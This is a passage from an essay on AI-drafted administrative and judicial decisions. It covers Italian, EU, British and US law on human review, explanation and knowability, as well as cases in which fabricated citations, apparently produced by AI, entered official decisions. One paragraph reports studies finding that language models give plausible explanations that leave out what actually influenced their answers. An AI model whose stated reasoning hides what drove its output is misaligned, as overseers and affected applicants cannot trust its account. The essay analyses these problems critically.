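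On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, vacated Wingate's later injunction in the case and ordered a different judge to take over. The ruling's grounds were broader than the use of AI, with which news reports connected it. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the majority relied on the fabricated material, on a nonexistent case that was still in the corrected order, and on what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The opinion drew on Wingate's own explanation of the role AI had played. The third judge joined only the paragraph that vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law was constitutional. The ruling is better authority on what happens to a judge whose orders contain fabricated material than on whether a judge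 may use AI to draft orders.

A Nevada litigant named Phillips sued a state judge for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI. Judges are normally immune from such suits, but Phillips argued that a ruling made with no human judgment was not a judicial act, so the immunity did not apply. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected this argument in 2026 because issuing a decision in a pending case is a normal part of a judge's work. Navarro did not determine whether the state judge had used AI or was allowed to. Her ruling protects a judge from damages but does not make the decision valid, so a litigant could still raise the same complaint on appeal.

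Autofit, an American employer, had less success in disowning a text. Daniela Melendez, an administrative assistant there, told a colleague her wage, and the colleague demanded equal pay. About two weeks later, Autofit dismissed Melendez. When she applied for unemployment benefits, the company told the Texas authorities in writing that she had "shared pay details with colleagues". Firing someone for discussing pay is unlawful. Autofit's witness testified that ChatGPT had written the sentence without input from the company, and that she could not recall reading it before she submitted it.

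The administrative law judge, Sharon Steckler, did not believe that ChatGPT had added the point about pay on its own, according to the law firm Parsons Behle. Steckler added that the company could have reviewed the text and removed the point. Autofit had to reinstate Melendez and pay her lost wages. Steckler's second reason supports holding the company responsible for the text, because a company that submits a statement unread should bear the risk that it is harmful, just as a municipality should bear the risk of a careless approval. But Steckler also used the sentence as evidence of why Autofit had fired Melendez. A sentence that nobody at the company had composed or read would be poor evidence of its motives, so it mattered that she did not believe the witness. Similarly, the reasons in an unread refusal bind the municipality but don't show why any person there refused the grant.

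### What the grant officer would have to do

Whether the housing officer has adopted the eighty drafts depends on which idea of adoption one applies. Under the most lenient, it is enough that the officer read the draft, could have rejected it and approved it. This is close to the Dutch court's approach to Valasek's chapters, and many offices work this way. It allows an officer to adopt a refusal by approving two fluent paragraphs that misstate the applicant's income, without checking the evidence. The 1936 ruling in *Morgan* also required the Secretary to appraise the evidence, though his staff could help him sort it.

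By that standard, the officer who knows the scheme and checks the one figure that determined eligibility has adopted the refusal, perhaps in a minute, and so has the officer who compares every sentence with the attached records. An officer who only glances at the name has not adopted it. The inquiry is incomplete because the agent never opened one record, but an officer can still have adopted the refusal.

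A stricter rule would require signers to reach their own view before they see the draft. None of these courts required that order. The British standard of independent judgment comes close, but McNall did not say whether he read the parties' documents before the summaries. The argument for the rule is that someone who starts from a finished refusal looks for mistakes in it instead of working out the answer from the file. Experiments can measure how often reviewers find such mistakes. The rule would also create evidence. If the officer had to enter a finding such as "income above limit" before the system displayed its draft, a court could read that entry without asking about anyone's thoughts.

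All three officers fail this test if they opened the draft first. The one who checks the decisive figure could pass by looking at it before opening the draft, which would take almost no extra time. In harder cases, committing early is also risky, because an officer who has recorded a hasty view may defend it against a better draft.

Reasons given after the conclusion can also look like advocacy. In *R. v. Teskey* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada presumed that a judge's reasons reflect the thinking that led to the decision, but it ordered a new trial because the judge had given his reasons more than 11 months after the verdict. An officer who decides in ten seconds and lets an agent write two pages of justification invites the same suspicion. Even if the officer forms a view before reading the draft, that view is not independent of the agent if the agent chose what went into the file.

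The strictest rule would require signers to write the reasons themselves, as Sheehan required of arbitrators and the guidelines require of Quebec's judges. All three officers would fail it, however careful they were. In five and a half minutes, an officer can write that the household earns 2,310 euros a month and the limit is 2,100, but cannot explain why an applicant's debts do not amount to hardship. The municipality would therefore have to hire more officers or give each of them fewer cases. The Yukos arbitrators and most ministers would fail too. The rule also does not guarantee that officers use their own judgment, because an officer can take the agent's conclusion and write a justification for it, as a barrister does for a client.

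Having the decision-maker write the text personally makes most sense where the law or the parties have entrusted a case to a particular person, such as an arbitrator whom both sides chose. In a grant case that depends on an income limit, nearly all the judgment required is in comparing the figure with its source, and having the officer write the text would add nothing. A hardship claim, by contrast, requires the officer to weigh circumstances, and an officer who first reads about them in a well-written draft that has already weighed them may not weigh them again. In such cases, recording a provisional view before opening the draft is worth the extra time. An applicant could rarely force the municipality to work in that order, since courts presume that officers consider what they approve, so the requirement would have to come from the municipality itself or from legislation.

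## The rule that a decision may not rest on the machine alone

American and Canadian courts have asked how much a signer must do to adopt somebody else's text. Italian judges reached a similar question through cases in which no human had looked at the result. They developed the principle of non-exclusivity, under which a human must be able to check, confirm or overturn an automated decision. Italian legislation has since adopted the principle, and European and British data protection law contain related rules. All these rules distinguish decisions that rest on the machine alone from those to which a human has contributed, but they differ on what counts as a contribution.

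### Teachers sent far from home

In 2015 a school reform, Law 107, authorised Italy's education ministry to hire teachers on permanent contracts under an extraordinary national plan. Candidates ranked Italy's provinces by preference, and those with the right qualification also chose between ordinary posts and posts supporting pupils with disabilities. The ministry had to work through each candidate's provinces in that order, and it used a computer program to do the matching.

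Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), called the results paradoxical in judgment no. 2270 (2019). The program had assigned teachers with years of service to areas they had never requested, hundreds of kilometres from home. Some had to teach subjects and age groups that were new to them. Within weeks, lower-ranked colleagues got posts in their own subjects and home provinces.

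The ministry also ran a national transfer round by algorithm in 2016, which led to similar complaints. It refused to show the algorithm to a teachers' union, and the union challenged the refusal in the TAR Lazio, the regional administrative court in Rome. According to the news site Molise Tabloid, the union later cited an expert report when it asked why parts of the code were missing and why different phases used different programming languages.

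The hiring plan may also have been a problem, along with the software. It filled existing vacancies first and extra posts afterwards, so the higher-ranked teachers may have had fewer places near home to choose from. If so, an official who checked each assignment against the vacancies open at the time could still have confirmed a result that was unfair overall.

### From prohibition to supervision

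In 2018, the Lazio court ruled for the teachers in a group of transfer cases. La Nuova Procedura Civile's *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019) reproduces its reasoning. The court held that no real administrative activity had taken place, because the ministry had handed the whole procedure to an impersonal algorithm that could not evaluate individual cases. Neither the complexity of the procedure nor the number of applicants could justify this. The court also held that an algorithm could never secure the guarantees of Italy's administrative procedure act, such as the right to take part, and that its use had left people without the reasons they need to challenge a decision and a judge needs to review it.

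In a later ruling the same court added that even a perfect computer procedure could not replace an inquiry by a human official. *I principi della legalità algoritmica* (Carloni, 2020) quotes a scholar who found this approach strikingly absolute. The complaint about missing reasons was sound, but it does not justify a complete ban, because a program with fixed rules can print the rule it applied.

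The Council of State took almost the opposite view in April 2019, when it decided an appeal over the 2015 hiring plan. It wanted authorities to be encouraged to let a program produce the final decision on large numbers of standard applications that call for no discretion. In its view, good administration required that such work be done without human intervention, partly because a program cannot be negligent or malicious. The rule inside the program is still an administrative rule that humans made, and it must settle every possible case in advance. Austria's Constitutional Court had reasoned similarly about fixed programs in 1980. The teachers won anyway, because nobody could tell why the program had failed to meet their legitimate expectations, and the results seemed to contradict the statute.

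The Lazio court was not persuaded. It repeated its 2018 reasoning in May 2019, seven weeks after the Council's judgment, and again in September.

In December 2019 the Council decided the ministry's appeal against one of the 2018 rulings (Consiglio di Stato judgment no. 8472, 2019). It went further than in April and found no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions, but it set two minimum guarantees. The algorithm must be knowable, and the decision must be attributable to the body with the power to make it, which must be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful. The Council then derived non-exclusivity from European data protection law.

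The ministry lost this appeal too, mainly because nobody could understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. Since the Council could decide the case on grounds of transparency, it announced the rule of non-exclusivity without having to say how much checking would have been enough. It repeated the rule in Judgment 881 of 2020 but did not settle that question.

### Checking, confirming, overturning

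Under the formula, the decision-making process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or overturning the automatic decision ("un contributo umano capace di controllare, validare ovvero smentire la decisione automatica").

*Controllare* here means to check, which requires something to check the draft against. If the draft is a refusal based on income, the officer needs the payslip and the income limit. *Validare* means to confirm, which an officer can do with a click. *Smentire* is usually translated as "overturn" or "refute", but its ordinary meaning is closer to "contradict" or "show to be false". An officer can stop a refusal by clicking a button marked "reject", but needs some knowledge of the case to show that the refusal is wrong.

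The three verbs are joined by "or", and all of them depend on "capable of". Read literally, the formula is satisfied if a human confirms the result and could have contradicted it. This is a weak requirement if "capable" means "permitted", since the housing officer may reject any of the eighty drafts. It is more demanding if "capable" has its usual meaning of "able". An officer who sees only the records that the agent selected is not able to contradict a refusal whose error lies in a record that the agent never opened, and an officer with a few seconds for each draft is not able to contradict much.

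The rule is also lenient about timing. Carloni points out that the human may contribute only after the machine has produced its outcome, and may do no more than validate it. Other passages in the judgment seem to differ on whether a human must actually check the result. One provides that the organ "must be able to" verify the result, which suggests a power. Another requires the authority to guarantee a check of the results once the algorithm has produced them, which suggests that somebody actually makes one.

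### The principle in Italian legislation

Article 30 of Italy's 2023 public contracts code repeats the Council's wording almost exactly. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, suggest that it may also require each authority to have a person who manages the algorithm and can explain it to bidders. They argue that an official who can explain an automated decision can reasonably confirm or reject it. This argument works well for a formula that scores bids, but an official who explains an AI-drafted refusal may only be repeating the draft.

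Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the principle beyond procurement. Under Article 14, public administrations may use AI to support their decisions but must respect the decision-making power of "the person who remains solely responsible" for them. Under Article 15, which covers the courts, every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on facts and evidence, and on adopting measures "shall always be reserved to the judge".

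Stefano Rossa, in a chapter of de Belvis's *Architetture giuridiche per la transizione digitale* (2026), reads both articles as expressions of non-exclusivity, as do Galetta and D'Ancona. But the Council's earlier formula starts with a decision by the machine and adds a human who can contradict it, whereas Law 132 starts with a decision by a person and lets AI support it. If the housing officer approves a refusal without reading it, the agent has hardly supported the officer's decision, because the officer had not begun to make one.

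Article 15 is stricter than Article 14 because it lists the steps of judging separately. A judge who signs a drafted judgment without reading it has adopted the measure, but has left the machine to assess the evidence, a step the law also reserves to the judge. Article 14 names a responsible person without specifying what that person must do, so a municipality could cite it to blame an officer for decisions the officer had no time to make.

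In a case Rossa describes, a pupil challenged a school's refusal to let her move up a year, and her lawyer cited precedents on building permits, reception centres and public employees' pay. The lawyer admitted finding them with AI tools. In October 2025 the Lombardy administrative court held that whoever signs a court document is responsible for it, whether the signer, an assistant or an AI system wrote it. It also held that the lawyer had a duty to verify the results, and sent the judgment to the bar. The signature made the lawyer responsible even though the lawyer had not verified the results, much as an unread refusal still binds the municipality.

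Carloni counts a decision as left to the machine if the automated step is decisive and the official cannot review its reasoning, even when the official formally takes part. This is a better test than the Council of State's distinction between algorithmic decisions and algorithms that merely support a human decision (Benelli 2025, *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*). The Council treats mere support as traditional administration with a computer's help, so an authority might argue that non-exclusivity does not concern signed drafts. But the distinction assumes that the decision remains strictly with the human, which is the point an applicant would dispute.

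### The European rule and the credit score

The Council took non-exclusivity from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Austria's new section 18a relies on the last exception. Laviola (2020), in *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico*, criticises the Council for not saying more about the exceptions.

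The European rule is therefore more permissive than the Italian formula in one respect, since legislation can allow a decision to which no human contributed. But it may be stricter about what counts as a contribution. The Council seems to accept validating a finished result, but Carloni doubts that this always takes a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture does not take a decision outside the article. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

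The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts (C-634/21). After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about her data and her score. SCHUFA explained broadly how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

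The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the applicant's score was low. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection. SCHUFA could explain the score, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to, and the bank usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

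A drafted refusal seems an even clearer case. Somebody still has to decide whether a score of 40 is too low, but the housing agent's draft already contains the outcome and the reasons. If the officer draws strongly on the draft, one can argue that the agent's finding is the decision under Article 22 and that the officer's click only carries it out. The municipality would then need legislation that authorises automated decisions, and would have to provide the safeguards required for them.

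One difficulty with this argument is that SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, and much of the Court's concern was that neither would have to explain the score. Here the municipality both runs the agent and issues the refusal, so the applicant knows whom to ask. But an authority could still avoid Article 22 by having an official click to approve the draft, and the Court also wanted to prevent circumvention.

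It is also hard to say when an officer draws strongly on a draft. An officer who approves 78 of 80 drafts may have checked each one and found two mistakes. The US Supreme Court observed about telephone charges that frequent approval does not prove inattention. It is better to ask whether the officer had anything besides the draft to base the decision on. An officer who compares the income on the applicant's payslip with the limit draws on the payslip, even if the draft led them to it.

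After the *SCHUFA* ruling, the refusal is still the municipality's act, not that of the software or its supplier, because Article 22 regulates how organisations may use personal data and doesn't determine who made a decision. But the ruling may help the applicants who are worst off under the Austrian reform, those whose refusal an official clicked through without reading. European law could treat the refusal as automated even if Austrian procedural law accepts the click as an approval.

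Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a public authority two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The Austrian employment service, AMS, had planned to use a program that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. The group affected the support they could receive. A lower court had allowed the system because advisers had the last word on each person's classification. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling and sent the case back. It held that the program's calculation could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined how advisers classified people, even though they had the last word.

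### Meaningful involvement and effective oversight

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a test of this kind. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

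The Act also makes it easier to use fully automated decisions, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must inform the person, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. These safeguards do not apply when officers are meaningfully involved, so an authority has a reason to exaggerate what its officers do.

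The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, advises in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other relevant factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. By that standard, reading a draft and finding it plausible is not enough. It is less clear whether the officer who checks the one decisive figure meets the standard. The guidance seems to require more, but if an income limit is the only issue, little else is relevant.

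Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. The Act lists systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for public benefits as high-risk, so an agent that finds applicants ineligible for housing grants would probably be covered. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the date for systems on this list to 2 December 2027.

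Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers can do, but it requires a human check when remote biometric systems, such as cameras that recognise faces, identify people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, though legislation can waive this for some police and border work. The EU's legislators evidently could have required a human check on every benefits decision too, but chose not to.

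### Is the power to overturn enough?

An officer who considers whether a draft is wrong and concludes that it is right has exercised the power to overturn it. The dispute is over whether somebody must do this for each decision, or whether it is enough that somebody could.

The Italian wording supports requiring the power alone, since "capable of" describes an ability. This reading also fits the way large organisations work, since a head of department can overrule any of the staff but reviews few of their decisions. If a program has fixed rules, checking every result is mostly wasted effort, because the authority learns more from testing the rules once than from reading ten thousand identical calculations. Officials could spend the time saved on difficult cases. A duty to check each case may also produce only the appearance of checking, since authorities can easily record an official's clicks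 but not whether the official thought about the case.

These are good reasons to let some decisions go out unchecked, but they give less support for calling those decisions human. The comparison with human staff fails here, as it did for determining influence, because no official has judged the case if nobody reviews the agent's draft.

The main argument for requiring an actual check comes from *SCHUFA*. The banks were always free to lend to someone with a low score. If an unused freedom to disagree were enough, the Court would have had no reason to look at how strongly the banks relied on the score. The Austrian employment advisers had the same freedom. The British test also depends on involvement in taking the decision, and an official who could have intervened but did not was not involved. Article 22 gives its right to each person individually, and an applicant whose refusal nobody examined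 gains little if an officer examined someone else's.

Rossa's comparison with rugby supports this view, although he uses it to show who is responsible. A referee who cannot see whether a player grounded the ball asks a video official, who studies the footage and reports what happened. The referee remains the lead decision-maker, but has watched the play and asks about a particular doubt. The housing officer, by contrast, receives a finished refusal without having asked anything, and has to work out what is doubtful in it.

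The power to overturn is therefore enough to keep a decision attributable to the authority, and the Italian formula may require no more. But in the EU and Britain, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions only if somebody uses that power in the individual case. An authority that cannot do this can still automate openly where legislation permits it, with the required notice and right to human review. It should not be able to avoid those duties by having an officer click to approve each draft.

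This choice could free a good deal of the housing officer's time. Suppose 60 of the 80 applications depend only on an income limit, and the law lets the municipality decide them automatically with a fixed program, with a proper right for applicants to object. The officer would then have about 22 minutes for each of the remaining 20, instead of about five and a half minutes for every case.

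## Knowing how the decision was reached and why

An officer with 22 minutes for a case has time to explain a refusal properly, but can do so only if they know how the draft came about. Italy's Council of State addressed the same problem from the applicant's side in 2019, when it developed the principle of knowability. Under this principle, people affected by a decision can learn that the authority used an algorithm and understand how the algorithm reached its result.

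### What people may find out

Under the Council's definition, people must be able to find out who built the algorithm, how they developed it, which data the algorithm treats as relevant and what priority it gives them. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can understand it and a court can review it. Everyone also has a prior right to know that an automated process concerning them exists, according to the summary of the December 2019 judgment in Studio De Michelis' *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo*.

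The order of priorities can decide a case. Suppose a program ranks grant applicants by income and uses the number of children only to break ties. A family with four children then loses to a childless couple who earn ten euros less. If the program ranked by children first, the family would win. Anyone who can read the rule can see this and ask whether the statute allows it.

A language model has no such ranking to disclose. The authority can name the supplier and publish the instructions it gave the model, the nearest equivalent of a rule. But an instruction to take account of hardship doesn't specify how much weight an applicant's debts should get, and nobody can look up that weight inside the model. Botti (2026) argues in *I procedimenti algoritmici e il diritto di accesso agli atti* that people need to know how a system was built and what data it was trained on before they can tell whether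 it has violated their rights. For a general-purpose model, that knowledge would probably help a refused applicant less than a list of the records the agent opened in their case.

French legislation has contained similar rights since 2016. As Botti explains, the authority must disclose when an individual decision is based on algorithmic processing, and must describe the rules and main features of the processing to anyone affected who asks. A students' union tested the limits of these rights in a dispute over university admissions, where the law kept the selection committees' deliberations secret. In 2020 the Constitutional Council accepted this secrecy while the selection was under way, but afterwards candidates could find out the criteria and the extent to which algorithms had been used. That is useful where a human signs an AI's draft, because the candidates did not have to show that a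 machine had decided alone.

### An agency that could not produce its own records

The Consiglio di Stato's judgment no. 4929 of 6 June 2025 arose from a dispute over farmland in Sardinia. The co-owners had learned that a man was claiming to be the tenant. They planned to sue him for damages and asked ARGEA, the regional agency that pays farm subsidies, how much he had received since 2015. ARGEA replied that algorithms handled the subsidies in a central computer system, and that only the consortium of companies running the system could extract the data, for a fee.

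The judges rejected the excuse because ARGEA had the power to process and pay the subsidies, and so was responsible for obtaining the records. The co-owners would only have to pay for copying. The judges held that an authority with primary competence in a matter cannot use the unknowability of its computer systems as a defence. They described knowability as an established principle, alongside non-exclusivity and a ban on algorithmic discrimination.

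The co-owners had asked for payment records, not an account of the algorithm, so the case did not test how much an authority has to explain. But under the ruling, whoever has the power to decide must be able to access the basis of the decision. Botti adds that a refusal like ARGEA's could make people think the authority had decided without full access to the facts it relied on. An authority that uses an AI agent might actually decide that way.

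### Explanations and trade secrets

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice gave more detail on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances inadequate. The agency disclosed little about the check, citing trade secrecy. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the agency might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

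Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. A company that relies on them must show the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria therefore could not keep a rule under which trade secrets normally prevailed. The Italian Council of State had taken a stricter view in 2019, reasoning that companies that put their software at the service of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. The Italian approach suits public decisions better, because an applicant cannot switch municipalities the way a customer can switch phone companies. But it helps only if the authority can obtain the information, and a small town that rents a language model may have no contractual right to it.

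The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* is tied to the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, so an authority can argue that the right does not cover drafts an officer has reviewed. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, it will also cover decisions that an authority bases on such a system's output. The person affected can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

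### What the signer has to know

These duties fall on the authority or the company and don't mention the signer. But a municipality knows only what its staff know and its records contain. Suppose an applicant asks why eight months spent caring for a parent elsewhere interrupted her residence. If the officer never considered the point, the only explanation in the file is the one in the draft, and the officer can only repeat what the applicant has already been told in the letter.

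Her right to an explanation therefore implies that somebody must learn how the decision was reached, and why, before the refusal goes out. The signer need not know everything. An IT department can explain how the model works in general better than a housing officer can, but it will not know which document was decisive in a particular application. To explain that, the signer has to know which records the agent opened, which available records it did not open, what rule it applied and which finding settled the outcome.

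A log can list the records, and might have shown the housing officer which one the agent never opened. Botti expects officials to check what the system proposes, correct or completely change it where necessary, and explain this in the written reasons. He does not expect them to repeat the whole inquiry, because the system would then only add to their work.

### Causes, written reasons and held reasons

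When a language model drafts a refusal and an officer signs it, "the reason for the refusal" can mean three things. It can mean whatever led the system to produce a refusal instead of a grant, including its training, its instructions and the records it found. It can also mean the reasons written in the draft, or the considerations the signer relied on in approving it. An officer who reads every word of the draft may still not learn what led the system to produce it.

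A human author's written reasons may also differ from what caused the decision, but the difference is easy to demonstrate with a language model. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If a draft opens with "refused" and then gives a justification, the justification cannot have caused that word. Many systems now work through a case in text before they write the answer, so the reasons can come first, but they may still leave out what decided the outcome.

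*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. The models were given worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). They then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in questions for models that reason before they answer. When a hint changed the answer of one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an officer cannot tell from a draft whether its stated reasons leave out something that influenced it.

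The gap between a draft's stated reasons and its actual cause does little harm when the law allows only one answer. Suppose the wording of an applicant's letter led the model to draft a refusal, but the draft cites a household income of 2,310 euros and a limit of 2,100. An officer who checks the payslip and the limit has a legally sufficient reason to refuse, and the applicant would have been refused whatever caused the draft. A hardship claim is riskier because the same debts can support a grant or a refusal, and a model can write a plausible paragraph for either. If the applicant's foreign name led the model to draft a refusal, even an unprejudiced officer who finds the paragraph convincing passes on the prejudice.

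The comparison that the EU Court suggested is a better way to find such causes than reading the draft. The municipality can run the same application again with a different name, or with 300 euros less income, and see whether the outcome changes. It has to do this many times to separate a real effect from random variation. An officer with eighty drafts cannot rerun each of them, so this is a job for whoever tests the system. The tests reveal only the factors that somebody thought to vary.

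### Pasquale's case against generated reasons

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, objects to generated reasons even when they are plausible. He takes accountability to mean giving an account of why something happened, and argues that in many cases a human should have to give that account in response to the applicant's arguments. He exempts simple decisions with little at stake. A fine for driving through a red light needs only a description of what the camera recorded, and an online system can issue a fishing licence if there is a person to appeal to.

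Nevada's unemployment appeals are not simple in this sense, because the law contains ambiguous terms and the transcripts may contain mistakes. Pasquale also cites experts who warn that a court there cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If a referee signs a false finding of fact without checking it, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected.

Defenders of such tools might compare them to law clerks, who have long drafted for judges. Pasquale answers that a clerk has some experience of the world the law applies to, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no sense of how a refusal affects a person. The point about prediction is weak, because how a model produces reasons does not settle whether they are sound. Experience could help in judging hardship, but it adds nothing when the task is to compare two incomes.

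His better answer, which does not depend on what models can do, is that the law may require the decision-maker to think. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred before deciding whether to protect it from development. He relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that the minister could have help finding out what the representations contained, but could not simply rely on other people's assessment of their worth. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary of the representations is considering "someone else's view of them". This is stricter than the American ruling in the stockyards case, which let subordinates sift and analyse the evidence.

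Australian judges have also been more willing to consider how much time a decision-maker spent. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), they found that a minister who had at most 43 minutes for two visa cases, with more than 700 pages of material, could not have given them the consideration the law required. Pasquale wants decision-makers to consider the core arguments themselves, though he does not think the minister had to read every page. If there are too many cases for one person to consider this way, he would have parliament share the work among more people.

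*Tickner* depended on a statute that required the minister to consider the representations personally. A housing officer may have no such explicit duty, and many grant decisions raise no substantial arguments. Pasquale also mentions an Australian and British doctrine that forbids officials to fetter their discretion, for example by treating a computer's recommendation as binding. That doctrine would apply to more officers, but only where the law leaves them a choice.

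### Officials also write their reasons afterwards

People do not always know why they decided something either. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that judges reach a decision by a hunch and then look for reasons to justify it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers asked to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. The shoppers said they had chosen for quality, and virtually all of them denied that position had mattered. So it seems unfair to reject an AI's draft because the reasons it gives may not be what produced it.

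This is a good objection to the view that written reasons should report what caused a decision, but reasons have other uses. An official who writes that caring for a parent does not interrupt residence can defend that sentence at a hearing, and will find it awkward to tell the next applicant the opposite. The sentence need not be an accurate account of how the official reached the decision, but the official does have to hold the reason it expresses.

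An AI-generated sentence can serve the same purposes if the signer understands it, checks it against the evidence and is prepared to defend it. Pasquale's demand that a human articulate the reasons is still reasonable for hardship claims, where the officer has to weigh circumstances.

Adam Samaha, a law professor whom Pasquale cites, argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be a sensible way to get good decisions at an acceptable cost. He also has doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", partly because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify. Even if rubber-stamping saves money, that does not explain why the letter should present its reasons as those of an officer who never considered them.

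### The *Chenery* rule and AI-drafted regulations

Under the *Chenery* rule, an American court judges an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and the agency's lawyers cannot supply better ones later. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they had bought during its reorganisation, relying on principles that it believed judges had established. The U.S. Supreme Court found that judges had established no such principles and sent the case back, even though the Commission might have had good grounds of its own. The Commission then reached the same result on those grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

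In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis apply the requirement that grounds be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained" to regulations drafted by AI. Their example, an extreme one, is a 2025 plan by DOGE, an office set up to cut federal spending, to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a human to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

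Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency which approves an AI-drafted text without examining it has abdicated its duties to deliberate and explain. It may also have ignored its duty to consider comments, since the D.C. Circuit has warned that an official who relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach that duty. The agency would also have to justify its choice of AI model, as agencies already must when they base a rule on a mathematical model. Ascher and Lewis concede that rubber-stamping on this scale may never happen. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

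On its own, the *Chenery* rule is easy to satisfy with a language model, because the document already contains the reasons when the agency publishes it. The rule relies on timing to separate an agency's own reasons from those its lawyers devise for a trial. That worked tolerably well when giving reasons in advance took effort, but an agency can now generate reasons like the lawyers' in seconds, before anyone has sued.

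Courts occasionally examine whether the published reasons for a decision were the real ones. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The evidence showed that the secretary had decided to add the question before looking for a justification, and the Court called the stated reason contrived. Ascher and Lewis think an AI-drafted rule could fail in the same way. This is plausible for DOGE's plan, which set the proportion of rules to rescind before anyone had reviewed them. The housing officer's case is different because the officer, having approved the refusal without reading it, has no reason for refusing the grant, secret or otherwise.

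### The policy note that could not be found

A British asylum case from July 2026 shows that written reasons can be far from anything a decision-maker could have known. A Moroccan woman had fled with her child after what she described as a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence. She feared that her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. According to The Law Platform's *UK Judge Questions Home Office's Alleged AI Use*, the Home Office refused her claim because a country policy note of July 2021 showed that Morocco offered women in her position enough protection.

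The Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use* explains that the country information in such notes serves as "the specific evidential basis for individual decisions". But the Upper Tribunal judge could not find the note cited in the letter in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it existed. He concluded that it apparently never had. He thought the references to it bore the hallmarks of AI and that, if so, this was "an extremely serious failing". The Home Office did not respond directly to his remarks about AI, and nobody has established how the citation got into the letter.

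The cause of the refusal is therefore unknown, although the letter states a reason. Whoever approved the letter cannot have read the note, and at most believed that it existed and described Morocco as safe. The official may have had other grounds for believing Morocco was safe. The Home Office later produced a different document, an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed in the proceedings. That note contained no general finding that Morocco would protect women from violent husbands or forced marriages. It recorded that child marriage was widespread and that the law did not explicitly make marital rape a crime. An American agency could not have defended its decision with a document produced so late, and this one would have weakened the case for refusal anyway.

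The judge compared relying on the missing note to relying on bogus evidence, which is just as bad if a tired official invented it. A Canadian judge took a similar view of an adjudicator's reliance on a "phantom" citation to remove the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that the error undermined the decision.

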